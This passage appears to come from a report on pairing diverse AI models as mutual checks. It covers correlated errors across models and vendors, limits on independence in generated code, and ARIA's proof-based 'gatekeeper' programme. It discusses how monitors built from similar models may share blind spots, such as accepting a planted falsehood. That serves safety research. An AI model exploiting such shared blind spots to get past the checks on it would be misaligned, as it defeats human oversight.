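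Some evidence suggests that a buyer could find suitable pairs from the models' text alone. Tieman and Markou found that models that wrote differently tended to share fewer errors. This held on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for how capable the models were and how similar their answers were in meaning. The average rank correlation was only −0.22, but it reached −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, so the relationship seems to hold for difficult questions, where a second opinion is most useful.

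The gains from mixing existing models are limited, though. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared code from twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of different models failed together less often than repeated attempts by one model, but voting gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their failures were independent. No group beat the best single model. Changing the programming language had a moderate effect, and changing the prompting strategy had almost none.

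Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. In data from Kim and colleagues, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. Chen found that errors on a mixture of fairly easy tests had a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Buying from another company therefore does little to reduce shared errors, and a funder would have to pay for deliberately different training.

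The strongest objection is that changes in data and training can't remove a flaw that comes from attention. If every transformer tends to rely on a false statement planted in a long document, one may be a poor check on another, even if they were trained differently. The models' independence may also be temporary. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring it again whenever a developer updates a model. It also points out that using different models gives no protection against a wrong specification, because they can all follow it correctly.

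Bishop suggests putting the diversity at a higher level, in systems that do different jobs. The British research agency ARIA is funding something of this kind through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to build "gatekeeper" AI that uses mathematical models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). In a later version of the plan, ARIA emphasises mathematical modelling and formal verification assisted by AI. A proof checker wouldn't share a language model's tendency to accept a planted falsehood. But someone still has to specify correctly what the proof should guarantee, and if language models write that specification, it could contain their shared errors.
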